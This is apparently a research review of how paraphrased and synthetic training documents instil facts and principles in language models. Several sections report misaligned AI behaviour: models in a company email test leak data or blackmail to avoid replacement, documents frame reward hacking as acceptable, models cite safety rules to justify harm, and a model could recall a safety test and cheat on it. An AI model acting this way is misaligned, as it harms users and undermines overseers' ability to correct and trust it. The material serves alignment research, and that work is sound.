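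Part of the advantage of varied examples may come from smaller weight changes rather than from variety itself. Training for 24 steps on one sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes generally cause more forgetting. Varied training also lowered the model's average score on a small general test of mathematics, knowledge and formatting, from 81.0% to 62.3% after 20 facts.

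### Two wordings in the same window

How a developer orders the wordings may matter too. During training, a model processes text in stretches called context windows and can use only what is in the current window to predict a token. If a window contains a passage and a restatement of it, the model can use one to predict the other.

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on repeating and rewording text, which an AI research system ran on small masked language models. These models fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and their corpus was limited to 10 million words of ordinary text. In some training windows, a passage was followed by an exact copy, and in others by a restatement. A reference model was trained without either.

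The test measured how much a source passage helps the model predict hidden tokens in a restatement:

A = N − T

A is N − T, where N is the loss with neutral text in place of the source and T is the loss with the real source. The test counted only tokens that did not occur in the source. Training on restatements raised A by 0.80 compared with the reference model, so the factor by which the source increased the correct token's probability became about 2.2 times as large. Training on exact copies lowered A by 0.81. A model trained to copy probably gives more probability to the source's own words, which makes its predictions worse when the restatement uses others.

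When the researchers put the two passages into separate windows, both effects mostly disappeared, although the models trained on the same text:

| Second passage | Change in A, same window (two runs) | Change in A, separate windows (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | −0.68 and −1.01 | +0.01 and −0.13 |
| Restatement | +0.71 and +0.82 | +0.12 and +0.03 |

The gain from restatements transferred poorly to human-written text. On matching passages from the standard and Simple English editions of Wikipedia, the gain was only 0.03 for tokens absent from the source and 0.24 for tokens present in it.

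These tests measured how a model uses text in its context window, while the biographies measured what it had stored in its weights. The tests are a reason to avoid filling a window with copies of one rule, but they don't show that putting several wordings together helps the model retain the rule better.

### A link in one direction

Even when a model has learned a fact well, it may recall that fact only in the order the training text used. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". One set of facts came in 30 paraphrases each, all with the description before the name. The largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when a new question supplied the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when a question supplied the name. For facts it had learned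 with the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and never in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

Thirty rewordings therefore had no measurable effect on answers to the reverse question. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found the same in their own setting, where reverse searches succeeded virtually 0% of the time even when the model had stored the facts perfectly.

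The loss explains much of this. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A. It does not train the model to predict A from B. Paraphrases that keep the order only add more training in the same direction.

The problem persists in newer models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still found close to 0% accuracy in reverse when they trained Gemma-3, a model with 4 billion weights, by ordinary next-token prediction. Accuracy improved when training hid words and made the model restore them using the text on both sides, but only if the hidden words sometimes included the answer to the reverse question. Even then, the model's internal activity suggested that it stored a fact and its reverse separately. Variation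 may therefore teach a model something closer to a set of one-way links from particular cues than the content itself.

Two remedies work at least partly. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact, in addition to ordinary text, and got far better results on reversal tasks. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". This raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights on reverse questions from near zero to about 50%. The added statements train the model to produce "Alice", though never from her husband's name.

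Berglund and colleagues ran one experiment with instructions that resemble behavioural rules. They trained Llama models with up to 30 billion weights on 1,100 instructions about how to answer particular questions, and included worked examples for 1,000 of them. One version of the instructions put the question first ("Answer <question> with <answer>") and the other put the answer first ("Answer with <answer> when you see <question>"). On the remaining 100 questions, the models gave the required answer more than 80% of the time after training on the first version and less than 7% of the time after the second, which was probably chance level.

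The instructions were arbitrary, whereas a model already knows a good deal about honest conduct from pretraining, so word order probably matters less for a familiar principle. It could matter more for an unusual rule, such as "The assistant names the cheap room when a guest asks for a lower price." This wording puts the conduct before the situation, but in use the situation comes first and the model has to produce the conduct. A developer could write hundreds of paraphrases that put the conduct first and get a model that explains the rule well but does not follow it when a guest asks for a lower price. At least some of the wordings should therefore start with the guest's request.

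## Spreading the same content over different kinds of document

Besides paraphrasing a text, a developer can change its structure, its intended reader and the points it covers. For example, the rule that a hotel's assistant must not deceive guests could appear in a staff manual, in a guest's review, or in a forum reply to a manager who wants to know why the assistant keeps mentioning the cheap room. The manual defines the rule, while the forum reply has to justify it and answer an objection.

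If a model learns more from such a mixture than from paraphrases, any of these differences could be the reason. Most of the experiments that try to separate their effects taught models facts and tested whether the models could recall and use them. Two, discussed last, taught something closer to a norm, one about the character of Google's Gemini and one about cheating on tests.

### Rephrasing compared with tracing connections

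In an early comparison, *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights the content of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. After training on the texts themselves, the model answered multiple-choice questions about them slightly worse than before.

The researchers then tried two ways of turning the books into a larger corpus. In the first, a language model rephrased each book many times, using three fixed instructions for easy, ordinary or very scholarly English. In the second, called EntiGraph, a language model listed the people, places and ideas in each book, then wrote about how pairs and trios of them were related.

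Training on 455 million tokens of EntiGraph text raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages from the books while answering. Accuracy rose more slowly with rephrased text, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens because the gap was already clear. They also asked models trained on nearly equal amounts of each kind of text to summarise the books from memory. The model trained on EntiGraph text made fewer false statements and covered about as many of the main points, though its advantage was generally smaller than on the questions.

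It may seem odd that rewriting helps when it adds no information. Yang and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account. Suppose a book connects A with B in one chapter and B with C in another. A model that memorizes only what it reads will learn both links but not the link between A and C. A new text about A and C states that link outright. If each new text covers a random pair, the share of all pairs that the model knows after t texts is approximately:

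K(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σₖ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of pairs that the source links directly, and C depends on how many pairs are connected by a chain of links. The pairs fall into types, where μₖ is the proportion of pairs in type k and aₖ is the chance that one new text supplies a link of that type. Some links appear early because many chains pass through them, and others take a long time, so the curve flattens as it approaches p + C. The formula fitted the measured accuracies closely. It also implies that no amount of rewriting can teach a link that does not follow from the source.

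This suggests that a list of paraphrased rules might not show how the rules relate to other goals. For example, a hotel's documents may include a rule against deceiving guests and a revenue target without mentioning them together. Paraphrasing each one still leaves them unconnected, whereas a document about an assistant that has to meet the target without deceiving anyone connects them.

### Varying the style or the topic

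Later work on the same books gives weaker support for mixing document types. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared rephrasing, EntiGraph and Active Reading, in which a model invents strategies for reworking a text and then applies them. They trained a newer Llama model of the same size on up to 700 million tokens. The gains from all three methods levelled off, and combining the three kinds of document was hardly better than using Active Reading alone.

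Rephrasing and Active Reading produced many styles but repeated the same topics, while EntiGraph covered more topics in much the same style. Han and colleagues suspected that both kinds of variety mattered, so they told the writing model to focus each Active Reading document on a particular question about the book. This raised final accuracy from 67.0% to 68.2%, but the benefit appeared only once the new text was more than about 100 times as long as the books. Spreading documents over more topics seems to help, but a developer with a small corpus might not notice the difference.

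Both of those figures come from training that was half documents and half questions with explained answers. With the questions added, the model beat the 65.3% that the original model scored when it could look up passages. No single method had done so. Even questions about an unrelated set of medical records gave better results than training on documents alone. Han and colleagues infer that the documents mainly supply facts, while the questions also teach the model how to retrieve them. This fits the experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, whose varied examples also gave the model practice in answering.

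### Other genres with the same number of tokens

The studies so far changed several things at once, including how much text the model saw. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers collected 36 documents that the OLMo-2 models could not have seen: 12 computer science papers, 12 opinions of US appeal courts and 12 medical case reports. Language models wrote paraphrases of each document, as well as blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about it. A question-and-answer page about a technical paper might include a confused student's question about why a term cancels and an answer that goes through the algebra.

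The researchers trained models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights under four conditions. The first used only the original documents, the second rotated through the originals and nine paraphrases of each, the third added the other genres to those, and the fourth used the other genres alone. Each condition had the same number of tokens about the 36 documents, so adding blog posts left fewer repetitions of the originals. General web text filled the rest of every batch.

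One set of tests asked for facts stated in the original documents. Another asked for inferences that combined several statements. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for the model with 7 billion weights in the most realistic version of the experiment, which resumed the model's own pretraining with its original data and a batch of 1,024 sequences:

| Text about the documents, added over 100 steps | Stated facts | Inferences |
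|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals only | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and other genres | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Other genres only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference here. The second and third rows differ on inferences by one or two questions out of 322. The other genres added several points on both tests, although accuracy stayed low.

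A gain on inferences is unsurprising, since a good explanation spells out what follows from a text. The gain on stated facts is more surprising, because the questions came from sentences in the originals, which the last group of models never saw. The researchers checked whether the new genres mentioned the answers more often and found that they mentioned them less often. The exact answer phrase appeared somewhere in the original documents for 70% of the factual test items, in the paraphrases for 60%, and in the other genres for 33%.

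Models trained only on other genres chose the right answer more often than models trained on the originals, but gave a lower probability to the exact phrases of the source. A developer who needs a model to quote a policy accurately should therefore keep some copies of the policy in the training mixture. These results suggest that the copies matter less if the model only needs to answer questions about the policy correctly.

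Some of the advantage could have come from the extra copies that the researchers used to equalise the token counts, since heavy duplication can do harm. In a run without these copies and with a smaller batch, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. The other genres alone scored at best 39.9% on facts and 46.5% on inferences, compared with 38.9% and 41.5% for paraphrases.

### What the other genres contribute

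A further test compared models trained on textbooks alone, blogs alone, Q&A alone, or a mixture, again with equal token counts. Accuracy ranged only from 38.8% to 39.8% on stated facts and from 44.7% to 45.7% on inferences. The mixture did best on a finer measure, the probability of the correct phrase, but its advantage was small. Han and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing document types. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the material is reworked in each of these genres, such as by explaining it, reorganising it and answering questions about it, and less from the number of genres.

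Background knowledge also helped, but it was not clearly better than paraphrasing. The researchers replaced some of the tokens about the documents with textbook chapters on the subjects a reader would need to know first. Compared with paraphrases of equal length, the chapters gave smaller gains on stated facts and about equal gains on inferences, or somewhat larger ones for legal opinions. By analogy, a model might apply a rule about conflicts of interest better if some of its training text explained what such conflicts are, but no one tested this with a rule.

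The strength of the model that wrote the documents made surprisingly little difference. The researchers generated the other genres with 11 model configurations of very different strength, and the models trained on them scored between 38.5% and 40.5% on stated facts, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. The best score came from a writer that knew the least about the subjects beforehand. Writers that produced more text tended to give better results, which again suggests that the amount of distinct material matters. Han and colleagues, however, found that models learned more from documents written by a model with 70 billion weights than from those written by one with 8 billion. The two studies used different writers and methods, so it isn't clear how weak a writer can be before its documents get worse.

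Larger models benefited more. The gain from adding other genres was small at 1 billion weights, clear at 7 billion, and greater still in larger models. Five other models with 7 to 12 billion weights also gained, by 1.2 to 3.3 points on stated facts and 0.3 to 5.9 on inferences. An experiment with blogs and explanations written by people showed the same trend with size, but it covered only two documents. Commercial models may gain more because they are probably much larger, but the largest model tested had 32 billion weights.

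### Why paraphrasing helped in some studies only

The same research may explain why earlier studies disagreed. A smaller experiment trained the 7-billion-weight model on six documents, with 64 sequences per step. When the model saw the exact text repeatedly, its ability to make inferences improved over about 20 exposures, levelled off, and then fell sharply as the model overfitted. With nine paraphrases in rotation, it kept improving until about 40 exposures.

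With 256 sequences per step, exact copies no longer caused this collapse and did nearly as well as paraphrases on inferences. On stated facts, paraphrases helped models of 7 billion weights or more when batches were small, but did worse than exact copies for two of the models with batches of 256. This is probably because larger batches contain more unrelated text, which also limits overfitting and leaves little for paraphrasing to prevent.

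Batch size could well explain why Allen-Zhu and Li reported large gains from rewording while Chang and colleagues found no lasting advantage over exact copies. Allen-Zhu and Li processed about 49,000 tokens per training step, compared with about 4.2 million for Chang and colleagues. But the studies also used very different models and tests.

How much rephrasing helps depends on the stage of training, because batch sizes differ. Large pretraining runs use large batches, where plain paraphrasing may add little, although rewriting the content in other genres still helped. Fine-tuning on a small corpus often uses small batches, where even simple paraphrases could protect against overfitting.

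### Stating an implanted fact and relying on it

The researchers in the tests so far asked models about the content of documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would also rely on a new fact when nobody mentioned it. They taught a Llama model with 70 billion weights false facts, usually one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and a language model produced 40,000 documents set in that world. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, and the researchers mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

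Direct tests were questions about the fact itself. Indirect tests were tasks that the fact should affect, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in a commercial kitchen, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

To measure the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. With the least variety, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the description. More variety greatly improved results on the indirect tests but had little effect on the direct ones, so a developer who only asked the model about cake temperatures would have seen no reason to vary the documents.

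This is probably the best evidence that changing the context has an effect that rewording alone does not. It is unclear how much of the gain came from variety itself, because a larger set of prompts also produces documents about more consequences of the fact, and some of these may resemble the test tasks. This is less worrying because O'Neill and colleagues found that a model could learn to use facts without examples of their consequences, though they did not test this on documents.

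Placing a fact in a document such as an article or report may also help. Slocum and colleagues found that their documents worked better than plain explanatory text that stated the fact directly, with no invented source or occasion, even when token counts were equal. Invented conversations worked as well as documents when the model learned to predict both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's words, as is usual in fine-tuning.

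### New documents or more passes over old ones

Writing tens of thousands of documents costs money, so Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a developer can write fewer and repeat them more often. Keeping the number of training steps fixed, they trained the model either once on 40,000 documents or about 20 times on 2,000. The smaller set worked just as well for the more plausible false facts, but less well for implausible ones. On open-ended questions about one implausible fact, 50% of answers were consistent with the false belief after training on the smaller set, compared with 80% after training on the larger one.

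When the model read each document only once, its beliefs typically began to change after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. The 20 passes therefore seem to have made up for a lack of documents when the fact was plausible. More documents kept strengthening belief in implausible facts after belief in plausible ones had levelled off.

A developer's principles probably vary in the same way. "Do not deceive the user" agrees with most of what a model has read about good conduct, so repeating a modest set of documents might be enough for the model to accept it as a description of itself. A rule that goes against common practice may need many more distinct documents. This extrapolates from the plausibility of facts to the familiarity of norms, which are different things.

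### Consistency matters more than realism

Writing many kinds of document gives a model more chances to distort the content. To test how much this matters, Slocum and colleagues started with deliberately poor documents that contradicted the invented world in places, referred to the fact only vaguely, and contained obvious signs that they were artificial, such as "[Name Here]". Another language model then revised the documents, focusing on one fault at a time.

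Removing contradictions and stating the fact more directly improved results substantially. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less. Replacing the people and institutions in the finished documents with famous or invented ones, or removing them, made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but that revision also changed a lot of other wording.

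The result is harder to apply to norms than to facts. A baking temperature is the same in a recipe and an engineering report, but a rule can have exceptions and must be weighed against other rules. One document might praise an assistant for telling a guest everything, while another praises it for keeping a different guest's booking private. The two could contradict each other unless both make clear why the cases differ. The more situations a corpus covers, the more such conflicts its writers have to settle in advance. Baines and colleagues followed this line of work in building the corpus for their invented trading charter. They broke the charter into separate targets, varied the documents and scenarios, and tried to keep the content consistent.

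### What carries over to norms

Slocum and colleagues note that they tested isolated factual beliefs, not normative ones. Their indirect tests are closer to adherence than recall questions, because the model has to identify the fact as relevant. But as in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, nothing rewarded the model for ignoring what it had learned.

Work on Gemini suggests that a varied corpus can teach a model which traits it is supposed to have well before it changes how the model behaves. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers that described Gemini as having certain positive traits. Their early models could name the traits more accurately but did not reliably show them in conversation.

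Documents in different genres often told the same story, so counting genres is a poor way to measure variety. Characters repeatedly criticised something Gemini had done, then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. The researchers suspect that this confused the training signal. They began to search the corpus for such patterns and to plan each document before writing it, deciding which trait it would show, what Gemini would do, and how the text would reveal the reason. They also came to think that the underlying description should cover how to trade traits off and when not to follow them, because a short list led to documents that forced a trait into situations where it didn't belong. They compared corpora that worked with corpora that didn't, but never tested these changes one by one, so this is practical experience more than experimental proof.

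Unlike Slocum and colleagues, Google DeepMind found stricter realism checks useful. The two findings may not conflict, because many of the checks removed stock plots and promotional language, which would also have made the corpus more varied.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a more serious limit. The study used the same generation process as Slocum and colleagues to write about 56,000 documents on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. The documents presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. After training, a Llama model with 70 billion weights described reward hacking more favourably when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged in a debate, which counts as success by the standards used for implanted facts.

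The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to cheat on coding problems. Models that learn this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. The documents were meant to prevent this by breaking the link between cheating and bad character, but the models trained on them became more misaligned. These models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without being trained on the documents.

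In a separate test, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a link the model had no earlier reason to make. Models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more predictably than they can override an old one. So a principle that fits the model's existing idea of good conduct may need little more than varied and consistent documents. If the principle contradicts that idea, the same documents could produce a model that endorses it in every interview but still generalises from the old association when trained on something else.

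## How a described rule turns into behaviour

A model trained on the sentence "the hotel's assistant does not deceive guests" learns a fact about an assistant. To act on it, the model must also treat the sentence as a description of itself, apply it when a guest mentions neither honesty nor rules, and work out what it implies for a question about room prices. Even the first step can fail. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) imagine Brad Pitt waking up with extreme amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take medicine every day. He won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

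Berglund and colleagues use the term "out-of-context reasoning" for a model's use of something from training that the prompt does not contain. They wanted to forecast the danger that a model with this ability could remember how a safety test works and cheat on it. Developers who train models on text that states principles rely on the same ability.

### Acting on a description without an example

The researchers invented seven chatbots. Pangolin answers every question in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. The other five give antonyms, wrong answers, the sentiment of a text, a name found in a text, or the fixed phrase "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". These are behaviours rather than facts, but they have no moral weight, and nothing in the main tests rewarded the model for ignoring them.

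Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on descriptions of seven chatbots, without any examples of their replies. The test prompt named a chatbot, gave its input and left the model to write the reply. Pangolin was described as replying in German, so a German reply to an English question about the weather counted as correct. In some versions, the training text also described three other chatbots and gave 50 demonstrations of each.

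| Training text about the seven tested chatbots | Demonstrations of three other chatbots | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2% |
| 300 exact copies of each description | No | At most 6% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description | No | 17% |
| Exact copies | Yes | About 0% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description | Yes | 37% |

Training on exact copies failed. The researchers attributed the 6% to noisy grading of one task, and five passes over the copies did worse than one. Paraphrases helped somewhat even when there were no demonstrations, but demonstrations had no effect without paraphrases. When the researchers kept the amount of text fixed and paraphrased only a tenth of it, accuracy was clearly above that of the untrained model. Some variety was therefore essential here, though this doesn't show how many wordings a model needs.

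ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, varying the style as well as the words, as in "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". The researchers checked by hand that none contained an example of the behaviour.

The demonstrations may have helped by teaching the model that, in general, a chatbot's description predicts its replies. A model can learn this by reading that a chatbot speaks French and then seeing it reply in French. Each demonstration also included a line in which the chatbot recalled its rule before answering. The standard test prompt did not encourage such a line, and the researchers found none in the replies they sampled. A prompt in the same format as the demonstrations raised the average only from 37% to 42%, so writing the rule out first made little difference.

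Scores varied widely between tasks. In the condition that averaged 37%, the model always produced the fixed phrase, the only task it could do by reciting part of the description. It gave the right antonym about 70% of the time and the right calling code about 60% of the time. It scored about 10% on names and sentiment, and zero on replying in German and giving wrong answers. GPT-3 models did reply in German to most questions in a harder experiment with a different prompt, so the zero for German does not show that the model was incapable of it.

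That harder experiment left out the chatbot's name and referred to it by its maker or a feature, such as "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". Separate training documents linked these labels to the names, so the model had to combine two documents. The best model tested scored only 9%. A deployed assistant has a similar problem if its training documents describe "Claude" or "Gemini" and its later training has not firmly taught it that this is its own name. OpenAI used documents about fictional AI systems rather than the model being trained, which may be one reason the documents made no consistent difference in its chat and agentic tests.

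Recalling a description was much easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to state a chatbot's task in response to new prompts, but the smallest GPT-3 model, trained with paraphrases and demonstrations, acted correctly only 10% of the time. Larger models did better partly because they were better at the tasks themselves, since accuracy also rose with size when the instruction was in the prompt. Models always did better with the instruction in the prompt than when they had to remember it from training.

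### What a description changes inside the model

Training on a description can make a behaviour easier for a model to learn later, even if the model does not show it at first. Berglund and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on their descriptions and another on the same text without the Pangolin descriptions. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for being in German, although the prompt was in English and did not mention German.

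After 500 steps, the first copy wrote in German 88% of the time and earned 9.2 points on average. The second copy never found the larger reward and levelled off at about 0.95 points. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it, and the descriptions apparently made German frequent enough for training to reinforce it. Descriptions of honest conduct might help in the same way when the reward favours honesty.

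Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a similar head start in supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing invented chatbots, one of which, Axolotl, prefers words that begin with vowels. They then fine-tuned it in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of such words, never mentioning the name. After four rounds, half the words in the model's replies began with a vowel. A model trained without the descriptions took all seven rounds to reach that level. The descriptions did not help the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the experiment covered only one behaviour, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

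GPT-4o became less likely to say that it was Axolotl as the rounds continued. By the sixth round it said so less often than before the rounds began, although its replies fitted the description much better. Forgetting could explain this, as Imran and colleagues suggest. Whatever the cause, a model's account of which description it is following is a poor guide to its behaviour.

Researchers do not fully understand how a few hundred sentences can have such effects. One possibility is that training mostly activates a concept the model already has. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a Gemma model with 12 billion weights that was fine-tuned to choose the safe option in many scenarios and could then describe itself as cautious. They fine-tuned it by training a small set of added weights, and measured what these contributed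 to the model's internal activity. The contribution pointed in almost the same direction whether the input was a training scenario or a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In effect, fine-tuning had added a nearly constant push towards caution. The words most closely associated with this push included "cautious" and "lowering".

These experiments went from examples to self-description, whereas Berglund and colleagues tested the reverse. Wang and colleagues did not study descriptions of chatbots, but if the same mechanism applies to them, descriptions should work best for behaviour the model has already learned. Berglund and colleagues used seven chatbots whose tasks all appeared in GPT-3's pretraining data, and they expect new tasks to be harder.

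### Model spec midtraining, step by step

In the chatbot experiments, descriptions supplied the content and demonstrations helped the model act on it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, combine the two in a training method meant for real specifications. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The method is meant to settle which principle ambiguous demonstrations illustrate. The researchers' example uses preferences about cheese:

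1. They wrote two specs that grounded the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, in different values. In one spec the reason was that the preferred cheeses are affordable, and in the other that they belong to American culture.
2. For each spec, they generated a varied set of synthetic documents discussing what the model prefers and why.
3. They midtrained two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one on each set of documents.
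4. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses the cheese preferences.
5. They tested both copies on subjects other than cheese.

The copy trained on documents about affordability consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy, trained on documents about American culture, endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the demonstrations were identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

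Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of why. Let D be the demonstrations, A the hypothesis that the assistant values affordability, and U the hypothesis that it values American culture:

P(A | D) / P(U | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | U)] × [P(A) / P(U)]

The last ratio is the odds before the demonstrations, and the documents can shift those odds. If both values predict the cheese conversations equally well, the middle ratio is 1 and the demonstrations leave the odds unchanged, so a model that began at 9 to 1 in favour of affordability would stay there. If some demonstrations fit only one of the values, they can quickly outweigh the documents, much as the contrary examples did in the trading experiment by Baines and colleagues.

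A neural network doesn't literally calculate these odds, and they explain only part of the result. When Li and colleagues gave the midtrained models ordinary instruction training without the cheese conversations, the models generalised less well. If the odds were the full explanation, the documents alone should have produced the same preferences as the documents followed by demonstrations. The demonstrations seem to have taught the models to express the value in conversation, even though they didn't show which value it was.

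The test measured stated preferences and opinions, so it is closer to a test of professed agreement than of adherence. A model also gives up nothing by preferring a cheap painting.

### A test in which following the principles has a cost

The same researchers then applied the method to a test in which a model manages a company's email and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. To behave well, the model must accept its replacement rather than try to prevent it through harmful actions, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

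The spec for this experiment covered self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges, without email or tools, in which an assistant followed the spec.

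Li and colleagues compared the full method with fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. The strongest version of this alternative included written reasoning in the demonstrations, following the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions for two models with 32 billion weights each:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 68% | 54% |
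| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The researchers report that neither stage alone came close to the two combined. This is clear for Qwen2.5 but less clear for Qwen3, where demonstrations with reasoning had already removed most of the harmful actions, leaving less room for the documents to improve the result. In both models, documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning also beat demonstrations with reasoning. This could matter to developers who read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour and don't want to train that reasoning directly, in case it becomes less honest.

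This is some of the strongest evidence that text stating principles can improve adherence, because it tests whether a model follows a norm in a new situation where doing so has a downside for the model. But the situation was new mainly in its format. The documents discussed fear of replacement at length, and replacement was the threat the model faced in the test. It is unclear how well the documents would prepare a model for a temptation they do not discuss.

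The documents may also have worked partly by demonstrating good conduct as well as describing it. In their independent stress test, Baines and colleagues found that models followed rules inconsistently when the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate them. They also found that the documents helped less when they removed demonstrations of those rules from the text.

Google DeepMind used a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash and got less dramatic results. It ran four safety tests, including a version of the company email scenario and one in which the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm a delusion. Fine-tuning on example conversations was the more dependable of the two stages and improved the results on all four tests, though sometimes only mildly. Training on documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the gain from the conversations, but the team spent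 many weeks on the documents before it got positive results.

### How many demonstrations the documents replace

A developer could also simply write more demonstrations. To test this alternative, Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Documents followed by demonstrations did better than the same number of demonstrations alone at every size they tested. To reach comparable results, the combined method needed far fewer demonstrations:

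| Model and type of demonstration | Reduction in demonstrations needed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | About 40 times fewer |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | About 60 times fewer |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | About 10 times fewer |

The method reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but not necessarily the total amount of training text. If each demonstration were 500 tokens long, 80,000 of them would come to 40 million tokens, about as much as the documents. The method is therefore most attractive when good demonstrations are hard to produce, which may be the case for long tasks involving tools or for situations the developer has not foreseen. Each point in this comparison came from a single training run, so the multiples are approximate.

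With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, the advantage disappeared on Qwen3, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. Plentiful, well-explained demonstrations may teach everything the documents would have taught. The test may also have become too easy to show a remaining difference, and Li and colleagues call for harder ones. The reasoning in those demonstrations may itself have stated the principles many times, so both methods would have shown the model text that states the principles, either in documents or in the assistant's own replies.

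### Bare rules, subrules and reasons

Developers disagree about what a spec should contain. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, and Anthropic's constitution relies more on explaining values. Anthropic hopes that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule does not cover. The opposing worry is that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and that a longer list of specific rules might cover more of those situations.

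Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules and what they require. The second added the reasons behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules until the spec was as long as the second. The models trained on each spec received the same number of tokens, both for documents and for demonstrations with reasoning.

Adding either reasons or subrules led to fewer harmful actions in the company email tests than the bare rules did. The models' written reasoning showed a further difference. After training on the bare rules, models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify doing harm, which the researchers call policy misuse. The table shows how often this happened:

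| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Li and colleagues report that training on the bare rules led models to cite those rules to justify harm. For example, a model that has learned a rule to protect the company's interests could, when threatened with replacement, argue that the company needs it and that blackmail therefore follows the rule. Training with subrules reduced the problem and training with reasons nearly removed it, although for Qwen3 the two differed by only 2 percentage points.

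### Explanation or further statement

The training text was the same length in each case, so reasons cannot have helped merely by adding more text. The equal length also makes the experiment a test of rewording, because documents based on a shorter spec have less to cover and must repeat each point more often. The models trained on the most restatement of the five rules did worst. Beyond some point, then, adding something new about a rule seems more useful than rephrasing it. The contrast may be less sharp than this suggests, because a language model asked to write thousands of documents about a bare rule will probably invent some reasons of its own.

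It is harder to establish whether reasons work as explanations. In the cheese experiment, the two specs stated the same cheese preferences but gave different reasons for them, and the models' later preferences followed the reasons. So the content of a reason matters, and it does more than a paraphrase would. But "this assistant values affordability" is also a rule, and it applies to fashion as directly as to cheese. A model could learn it as a second, broader rule without connecting it to the rule about cheese.

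Demonstrations about cheese strengthened the models' preferences about unrelated goods, which hints that the models connected the cheeses to a wider value. However, practice at expressing any preference might have had a similar effect.

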